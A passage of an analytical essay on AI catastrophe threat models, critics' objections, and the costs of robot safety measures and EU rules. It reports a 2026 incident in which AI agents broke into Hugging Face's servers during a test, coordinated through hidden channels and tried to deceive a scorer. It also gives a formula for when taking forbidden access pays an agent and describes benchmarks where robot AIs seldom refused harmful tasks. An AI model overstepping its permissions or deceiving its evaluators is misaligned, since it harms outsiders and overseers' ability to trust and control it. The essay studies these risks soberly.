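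People made the same error when forecasting. One group of students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America the following year at 2.2%. Another group put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. At a 1982 forecasting conference attended mostly by professional analysts, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

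In RAND's scenario of an attack on the port of Los Angeles, some robots start fires while others hold off the emergency services. As with the invasion of Poland, each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in AI catastrophe, made this point himself in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invited readers to count the details that futurists add to their predictions.

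The analysts' judgment is partly defensible, because someone who had not thought of Poland learned something from reading about it and had a reason to raise the estimate. That doesn't excuse the students who compared both statements about Linda side by side, but it does suggest a use for scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but were a misleading way to estimate its probability.

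The same paper also provides the best reply to this objection. People who judge by scenarios tend to overrate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Reassuring stories often depend on such a series of steps. For a fleet to stay safe, a test may have to catch the fault, an alert reach a person, the person understand it and the stop command arrive. If each step works 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all four work only 81% of the time. Judging by scenarios can therefore lead people to overestimate the risk of one detailed catastrophe and underestimate the combined risk of many less dramatic ones.

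People are less likely to judge a combination of events more common than one of those events alone when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 cities with robot fleets and estimate how many would have a fault that blocked a hospital, then how many of those would have a death as a result.

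The events of 2026 haven't weakened this objection. A real break-in is good evidence for the steps that happened, but it may also make the later steps of a scenario that begins with a break-in sound more credible.

### AI as an ordinary technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the most developed alternative to these threat models. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control. They expect AI to become far more advanced.

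Their first argument is that adoption is slow. Even when a new method appears quickly, companies have to build products from it and people have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite data, now more than two years old, showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

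Second, they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Loss of control requires both steps in a chain:

more capability → more power → loss of control

People who fear superintelligence often assume that nobody can stop capable AI systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining power. In practice, their approach is close to that of Stix and colleagues, who want to limit affordances and permissions, though the two groups disagree about how bad things could get.

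Their third argument is that ordinary safety engineering works, including access limits, audits, automatic cut-offs and designs that fail safely. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm to lose out to a less careful rival. They also think that markets often reward safety. Waymo was cautious and leads its industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. They give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and might steal them. They expect its owners to switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

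Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. This third argument became weaker in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Outsiders were harmed by the kind of testing that is supposed to catch misbehavior.

Other facts about the attack support the critics. The UN panel's default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames management and warns against inflated claims, though Recorded Future sells security services. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restricting AI could leave defenders without the tools they need. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Ordinary engineering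 would probably have prevented the break-in, but after 2026 it is harder to believe that companies will reliably apply it in time.

The argument about slow adoption has held up better, at least for robots. Humanoid shipments grew quickly in 2026, but few of the machines went into factories. But slow adoption limits only how fast machines arrive. A parcel firm might take ten years to buy 3,000 robots and then give all of them the same fault in one night. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Their reassurance therefore doesn't cover the machines best able to kill, and the rapid spread of AI guidance among Ukrainian drones doesn't contradict it.

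The essay still attracts replies. One of them, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the reply's author admits to wanting the same. That may explain why people read the essay, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

A later defence, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recommends resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working, but makes the more important concession that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. It warns that if they don't pay, they may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The case for treating AI as a normal technology therefore depends on institutions doing their ordinary work well, and its defenders aren't sure that they will.

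### Chances to stop

Some critics are more confident that people would intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, which would give humanity many opportunities to change course.

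Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. They think checkpoints after superintelligence would fail, because a superintelligent AI could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. Checkpoints before superintelligence require people to recognise a dangerous system and agree not to build it. Both are difficult, since new abilities often surprise developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

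The second half of this reply is better than the first. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as far exceeding people in virtually every domain, so most of the AI's victories follow from the definition. Even so, power lines need physical repair, which profitable trading doesn't provide. People can sometimes intervene late with systems that exist now, as Hugging Face's staff did when they shut out the agents.

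The checkpoints argument now looks weakest for the early opportunities, which Swoboda and colleagues considered the most promising. OpenAI's staff had such an opportunity in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alert. Schmidt himself had become more worried by 2023, though more about malicious use of AI than about a superintelligence.

### Ambition and intelligence

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who led research at Meta for many years, believes that these threat models wrongly assume intelligence brings a desire to dominate, when the cleverest people are seldom the most eager to rule. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, for whom rank was useful. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would want to dominate only if someone built in that desire.

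The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, an idea known as instrumental convergence. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, whatever an AI's final goal is, it will probably do better if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps anyone from changing the goal. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off.

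A small calculation shows why no lust for power is needed. Suppose success at a task is worth 1. With permitted means, an agent succeeds with probability p, and with forbidden access it succeeds with probability q. If c is the penalty it expects for taking that access, then taking it pays when

q − p > c

If a task is impossible within the rules, p is zero, so a forbidden route with a 20% chance of success is worth taking unless the expected penalty is above 0.2. The agent may not value servers and passwords in themselves.

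LeCun replied to Russell that engineers can put safeguards into a machine's objectives and correct them as problems appear. In the formula, this means making c large enough. It works for shortcuts that engineers foresee, or for new ones that the machine recognises as similar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. But knowing that something is wrong may not be enough to stop a system, since Claude Opus 4.7, which was not superintelligent, recognised that it had broken into a real company and continued anyway.

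The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far against LeCun's objection. Nobody gave the agents a desire for another company's servers, but they broke in to help themselves pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to maximise one score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous, like the program in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also fixated on a score, but they were effective enough to break into the servers.

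LeCun could fairly respond that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded overstepping, so in that sense somebody did build the behaviour in. But this would remove most of the reassurance from his argument, since it means that developers can build in dangerous habits without intending to. His narrower point still stands. The agents showed no wish to rule anyone, and people who propose a threat model in which an AI seeks lasting dominance have to explain where that aim would come from.

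### Blame and attention

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, object less to the predictions than to their effects. In 2023, they and two co-authors of their earlier paper on the dangers of language models responded to the call for a pause by arguing that talk of powerful digital minds hides what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text and images. They also argued that such talk makes the machine seem responsible for harm, when the people who built it are responsible.

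The claim about attention is easier to test. Swoboda and colleagues break it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, makes companies' public statements focus more on the future, and leads politicians to do the same. They found little evidence for any of these. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks while signing several about present problems, including deepfakes.

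Two more direct tests had similar results. Erich Grunewald, whose December 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked at search traffic and at funding for organisations that work on AI ethics. He found that interest in present harms had held steady or grown as the warnings about extinction became louder, though this can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi addressed that problem with an experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed different headlines about AI to samples totalling 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout.

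These results cast doubt on the claim about public attention. They are weaker evidence about legislators' time or research budgets, where a choice may be unavoidable. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some conflict is likely because, for instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the response to the Hugging Face attack included questions from Congress, disclosures by two other laboratories and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". This response looks more like scrutiny of the companies than a distraction from them, though it does little for exploited workers.

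The objection about blame has become stronger. The sentence "AI agents attacked Hugging Face" is true, but it leaves out the company that switched off the safeguards, set tasks that were probably impossible and missed the warnings. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "speculative non-fiction about AGI", which it says treats AI less as a technology than as a magical substance that dissolves human institutions. Such accounts give governments and managers little role in what happens.

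A threat model can avoid this problem. The investigators in Tempe explained how Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian and still criticised Uber. Marcus puts a reckless owner at the centre of his list, and Carlucci and colleagues look for hazards in how a company organises its work. The objection is therefore a good reason to include the people who chose each ingredient, but not to ignore what the machine did.

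Some critics go further and argue that if AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, society should work on those failings and needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample, in which separate research teams each behave sensibly but their results are dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument could call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological accident would involve a human failing by definition, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

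Deciding which failings matter also takes some study of the scenarios. A security team that had never imagined agents cooperating would have had little reason to check whether agents could pass messages to each other through a shared software store.

### Predictions that could fail

Years without a disaster can't disprove a prediction that gives no date. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and nobody can yet show that he was wrong. Theories about AI deception are even harder to test. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour in a test is consistent with the AI being either dangerous or safe.

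Narayanan and Kapoor add that the probabilities in these debates have no proper basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate odds, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or an exact model of one. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might establish this. On this view, the uncertainty is a reason to investigate. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would.

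Investigation is possible because a catastrophe has precursors. A threat model that says agents will use forbidden means when a task is hard makes a claim that researchers can test without waiting for anyone to die. Bayes' rule shows how much a result should matter. If H is the threat model and E is the result, then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose someone thinks a threat model has a 10% chance of being right. The model predicts a 50% chance that agents in a certain test will attack an outsider, while rival models predict 10%. An attack should raise that person's confidence in the model to about 36%, and a test without one should lower it to about 6%. Anyone who would accept the first change has to accept the second. Both sides also have to fix their predictions before the test, or each can claim afterwards that it expected the result.

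Researchers can also test for deception, though less easily. A deceptive system should behave differently when it has good reason to think nobody is watching, and researchers can examine its internal workings for signs of this. Finding no difference would be some evidence of safety, though weak, because the system might have detected the test.

80,000 Hours writes that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality", while acknowledging that the incidents of 2026 did no significant damage. That claim is reasonable for the early steps, since agents did seek unauthorised access, cooperate through hidden channels and try to deceive an automated scorer. The later steps, in which an AI escapes control for the long term or kills large numbers of people, remain untested. The objection that no evidence could count for or against these models is therefore now much weaker for the early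 steps than for the later ones.

Recent warnings vary in how easily they can be checked. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This warning has a deadline of September 2027 at the latest, but because it is qualified by "might" and "unless", almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, as The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports. Human survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against his estimate, since he gave it a 90% chance, and extinction would leave nobody to check.

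The critics are also open to the charge that evidence can't count against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological, and say that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also say that readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. By that reasoning, a strong model presumably wouldn't be evidence against their view either.

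Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. The second prediction needs a clearer standard for how large a sacrifice counts, which critics and supporters would have to agree on in advance.

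Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research designed jointly by people with opposing views. A useful first subject would be how often agents overstep in ordinary commercial use. The rates from the summer of 2026 all come from hacking tests with safeguards removed, so each side can still claim that the rate in ordinary use would support its view.

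## Which ingredients can be removed, and at what cost?

People who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on a precaution if it is cheap or useful for other reasons. Suppose a measure costs C, saves B by preventing everyday accidents, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d. If the catastrophe would do harm L, the measure is worthwhile when

B + dL > C

If B alone exceeds C, the measure pays for itself even if d is zero, and policy analysts call it a "no regrets" option. A brake that costs $200 per robot and prevents $500 in finger injuries would qualify. Restrictions on what robots can do are harder to justify this way.

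### RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues, who built RAND's threat model of hijacked fleets, arrange safeguards for civilian robots in a pyramid with three levels.

Safe design is at the bottom. A robot should cope with traffic, weather and people. Humans should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. If a robot breaks down, its software should move it out of the way, such as to the corner of a room or the side of a road. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair. The parcel robots outside the hospital were programmed simply to stop, which kept them in the ambulances' way. Following these priorities would have cleared the lane, provided the robots had somewhere else to go.

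Security, the middle level, includes protection against hackers and against people who tamper with the machine itself. One of the example policies would let robots accept software updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station, so an attacker couldn't reprogram a robot while it was driving. But this would do little about the faulty update in the parcel story, because 3,000 robots that charge overnight would all have it by morning. The firm would also have to stagger its updates, which would leave some robots exposed for longer when an update fixed a flaw that criminals were already using.

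The top level consists of liability, standards, laws and bans. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning weapons on civilian robots and keeping robots away from especially vulnerable sites. They would also consider a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. A milder measure is to fit each robot with a beacon that broadcasts its location and status. US federal rules already require drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, according to Perlo and colleagues.

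Some of the example policies conflict. One would stop robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, while others would require receivers for remote control, keep-away signals and emergency shutdown. If every manufacturer had to install the same shutdown receiver, a criminal who learned to imitate the signal could stop robots of every brand at once. The receiver would therefore create a new common-mode failure, but it may still be worth having because a shutdown is less dangerous than a hijacking.

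### Less capable robots

Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones, because a hijacker can do only what the robot can do. Borrowing the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity, they argue that a robot should have only the features its job requires and that its makers should have to justify any addition. A robot that never handles objects doesn't need hands, and one that lifts elderly people could have a limited grip. They would also restrict where robots are used, accepting a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices but banning it from the Oval Office, where it could spy.

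They worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run an AGI. Removing any one of these would weaken their worst case. A robot with less onboard computing could still walk and carry things, but it would depend more on distant servers. A fleet that loses its servers can stop all at once, as Baidu's apparently did in Wuhan.

Another example policy would ban AGI from robot controllers and instead use narrow AI built for navigation and particular tasks. But the industry is moving toward general-purpose frontier models, which Rachman and colleagues report are showing an "astonishing ability" to run robots. Even if none of these models is an AGI, this trend makes such a ban harder to introduce later.

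A ban also requires people to agree that it is necessary, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Some makers might ignore the rules or exploit loopholes, perhaps by selling a robot with a weak computer and an empty slot for a more powerful one.

Rachman and colleagues illustrate the economic cost of doing without humanoid robots with an imaginary care home in 2036. The same humanoids carry coffee, restock cupboards, collect laundry and make beds, which gives the exhausted staff time to talk to residents. Specialised machines could do some of this work, but the home would need several kinds, and staff would probably still have to make the beds.

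Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are "few—if any" comprehensive no-regrets options for restricting combinations of robotic capabilities without jeopardising economic competitiveness. Measures that don't limit capability, such as safe parking places, better locks and staggered updates, might still pay for themselves by preventing ordinary accidents.

They want governments to act now, while designs are still fairly easy and cheap to change, and to set up dedicated authorities, much as the United States did for aviation. But regulators who act early might restrict the wrong feature. A rule about humanoids, for example, could miss AgiBot's wheeled models.

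### Safety without the AI's judgement

Restricting a robot's body does not remove the AI's decisions. Barez wants to separate the robot's safety from those decisions, with safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right". He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. He argues that kitchens and hospital rooms have nothing like the lanes and traffic laws that make behaviour predictable for self-driving cars, which regulators usually look to for guidance.

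His film-script test showed that a user could talk a robot's AI out of refusing. In a newer test, the AI often didn't refuse in the first place. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled pairs of real robot arms. Researchers repeatedly asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. These results show that refusal is a weak safeguard, but they don't show how many people such robots would hurt, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task.

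A no-entry zone has to be large enough for the arm to stop in time. If a person approaches at speed v, the arm moves towards them at speed u, the robot takes t seconds to react and the arm then travels a distance b while braking, the minimum distance is

D = (v + u)t + b

For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking distance of 10 centimetres, D is 85 centimetres. At that distance, a robot in a narrow kitchen would hardly ever be allowed to move. Slowing the arm to 0.2 metres per second and its braking distance to 2 centimetres reduces D to 53 centimetres. If the sensors also react in 0.1 seconds, D falls to 19 centimetres.

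Even a small zone would prevent the robots in the care home from handing anyone a cup of coffee. The zone would have to open for some tasks, and if the AI decides when to open it, safety depends on the AI again. A fixed rule, such as allowing contact only at very low speed and force, would avoid that dependence, but the robots would work more slowly.

### A kettle of boiling water

Suppose a robot is pouring boiling water into a mug, as in Barez's example, when a child reaches across the counter.

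A no-entry zone can stop the arm from hitting the child, but it won't keep the water away unless it also covers everywhere the water could go. Water poured from half a metre up lands in about a third of a second. A robot with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would therefore begin to stop at about the moment the first water arrived.

The brake helps only if the kettle is still upright, because a frozen arm holding a tilted kettle will keep pouring. To stop the pouring, the robot has to turn the kettle upright, which takes power and a working controller. A brake that cuts all power could also loosen the robot's grip or make a two-legged robot fall over while holding the kettle. Limits on speed and strength don't help much either, since water from a gently tilted kettle is just as hot.

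Changing the kettle would be more reliable. A kettle that heated water only to a lukewarm temperature could not scald anybody, but it could not make good tea either. The same approach works better for a bath, such as the "nice and toasty" one a resident requests at the start of Rachman and colleagues' care-home story. A valve that limits the temperature of the tap water would prevent a scald however the robot interpreted "toasty", and the resident would still get a warm bath.

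Such a valve works without having to detect anyone, as do weak motors and short arms, but a no-entry zone depends on the robot's sensors. *Open questions in physical AI safety* notes that a safety filter acts on the perceived state of the world, not the real one. If the sensors mistake a child for a cushion, the robot won't put a zone around the child, and a separate safety system can make that mistake as easily as the main AI.

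However, mechanical limits that let a robot pour boiling water into a mug also let it pour the water on a hand, so the robot still needs good judgement. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* reports that researchers there consider an understanding of context critical to robot safety, and that efforts to align chatbots with human values don't provide it.

Rachman and colleagues rely more on the robot's own judgement than Barez does. In their care home, the robot's "brain" detects hazards, predicts possible outcomes and chooses the safest plan. They call reliability a core need, because people must be able to predict what a robot will do before they can use it. A robot needs both reliable judgement and a brake. Even if it is nearly always right, a brake can turn its rare dangerous mistakes into harmless stops. But a robot that stops a hundred times a day is no use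 to a busy care home, and the staff will be tempted to disable the brake.

Neither a zone nor a brake would have cleared the hospital entrance, because the parcel robots had already stopped and weren't touching anyone. The off-switch that Mint's *All alone with a robot* recommends for a home robot is also limited. It makes sense for one machine in one room, but stopping 10,000 robots by hand would take thousands of people, and stopping them by radio would require putting back the shared receiver.

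### Rules for civilian robots

Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU policy in 2025 and found that it covered physical harm and privacy much better than job losses or concentrated power. A British law of 2024 made an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself, but nothing comparable existed for robots that care for people at home.

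The review identifies three main gaps in safety rules. No suitable process existed for certifying robots that can move freely through homes, shops and schools. There were few reliable tests of how such robots behave, and no law required makers to use them. Rules on monitoring robots after sale were vague and didn't make clear whether the user, the government or a private company should do it. Perlo and colleagues also ask whether an embodied AI should be allowed to build others. Existing policy hardly addresses this question, which may be the most important gap for anyone worried about self-sufficient AI.

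Liability is unsettled too. Barez asks whether the user, the maker of the body or the developer of the AI should take the blame if a robot injures someone. He expects companies to favour speed over safety until regulators decide. The EU has partly answered the question by expressly covering software and AI in its updated product-liability rules, according to Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*. In the United States, the rules for home robots remain fragmented and partly outdated, according to AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*.

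The EU's main law for robots will soon be its Machinery Regulation, which covers software, autonomy and cybersecurity as well as moving parts. According to Perlo and colleagues, it prohibits a machine from performing "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", which is close to Barez's no-entry zones. But if a robot's defined task is to tidy the house, its movement space could be the whole house. The regulation does not cover self-driving cars or aerial drones.

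The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by putting a person in charge. For most robots, however, the duty will now come through the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the European Union removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to that regulation.

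| Date | Change in EU law |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and machinery leaves the AI Act's direct high-risk regime |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in other regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery are due |

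The amendment also protects existing products. If the maker of a program that helps run a power grid lawfully sells the first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

Supporters of the change argued that it would cut compliance costs. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the Parliament's negotiators had wanted to exempt all such regulated products from the Act, because a second layer of rules would duplicate work for industries that were already heavily regulated. The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that AI safeguards for machinery are now unsettled for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of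 why.

The complaint about timing is only partly fair, because the rules for AI in other regulated products also don't apply until August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that machines must still meet the general health and safety requirements in the meantime. The unions' better argument is that nobody knows what the replacement rules will contain.

Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards until then, but most of them don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management.

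The definition of a "safety component" may leave another gap. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it covers an AI system whose failure could endanger people, but not one that only improves performance or convenience. The parcel firm could argue that its planner only optimised routes, even though the queue put the patients in the ambulances at risk. A regulator might not have considered the question before the queue formed.

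The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary safety standards for robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, including how to assess risks and design stopping functions. ISO 13482 covers service robots and, according to Perlo and colleagues, emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor.

Walking robots need different rules from factory arms. Cutting the power to an arm usually makes it safe, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. ISO 25785-1 is meant for robots that must balance actively. In June 2026 NVIDIA said it was contributing to this standard and helping to lead work on another for AI in safety systems. NVIDIA sells safety hardware and software for robots, so it has a commercial interest in what the standards require.

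Perlo and colleagues leave China out of their review, though they say its emerging rules deserve more attention. This is a large omission because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. A Chinese robot sold in the EU must meet the Machinery Regulation, but European law does not protect people around the much larger number of robots that stay in China.

### What each measure costs

| Measure | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
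|---|---|---|
| Safe parking places and staggered updates | Space, and slower security fixes | Harmful aims, and harm through networks or people |
| Specialised robots and banned combinations | Lost uses and a less competitive industry | Bad decisions within the robot's remaining abilities |
| No-entry zones and physical brakes | Slower work and frequent stops | Blocked roads, and plans that misdirect a whole fleet |
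| Limits on an AI's permissions | Less useful agents, and more requests to staff | Harm the AI can do with what it may still use |
| Human approval of hazardous steps | Staff who are free to respond at once | Dangers nobody has recognised as hazardous |
| Strict liability for makers and operators | Insurance, and products that arrive later or not at all | Harm too large for the company to pay for |

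Human approval requires far fewer reviewers if it applies only to a few physical actions. The fleet of 10,000 robots considered earlier needed 5,000 reviewers on duty when every robot made a decision each minute. If only one decision in 1,000 involves opening a fuel valve or entering a bedroom, five reviewers could handle the average load, though the firm would want more for busy moments. A lock on the valve could trigger the request for approval, so the AI wouldn't have to recognise the danger. But reviewers wouldn't see dangers that arise from a combination of ordinary decisions, such as four hundred routes that each look harmless but end in the same lane.

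Liability would put pressure on the careless owners Marcus worries about, and it doesn't require regulators to predict which design will fail. Its weakness is that a company can lose only what it has. A firm worth $1 billion has a strong reason to prevent a $50 million accident, but a $50 billion catastrophe would cost its owners no more than a $1 billion one. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, although insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

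Limits on permissions have the broadest effect, but they also depend most on the company's restraint. A company can usually widen a permission with a few keystrokes, whereas it would have to replace a delivery robot to give it hands.
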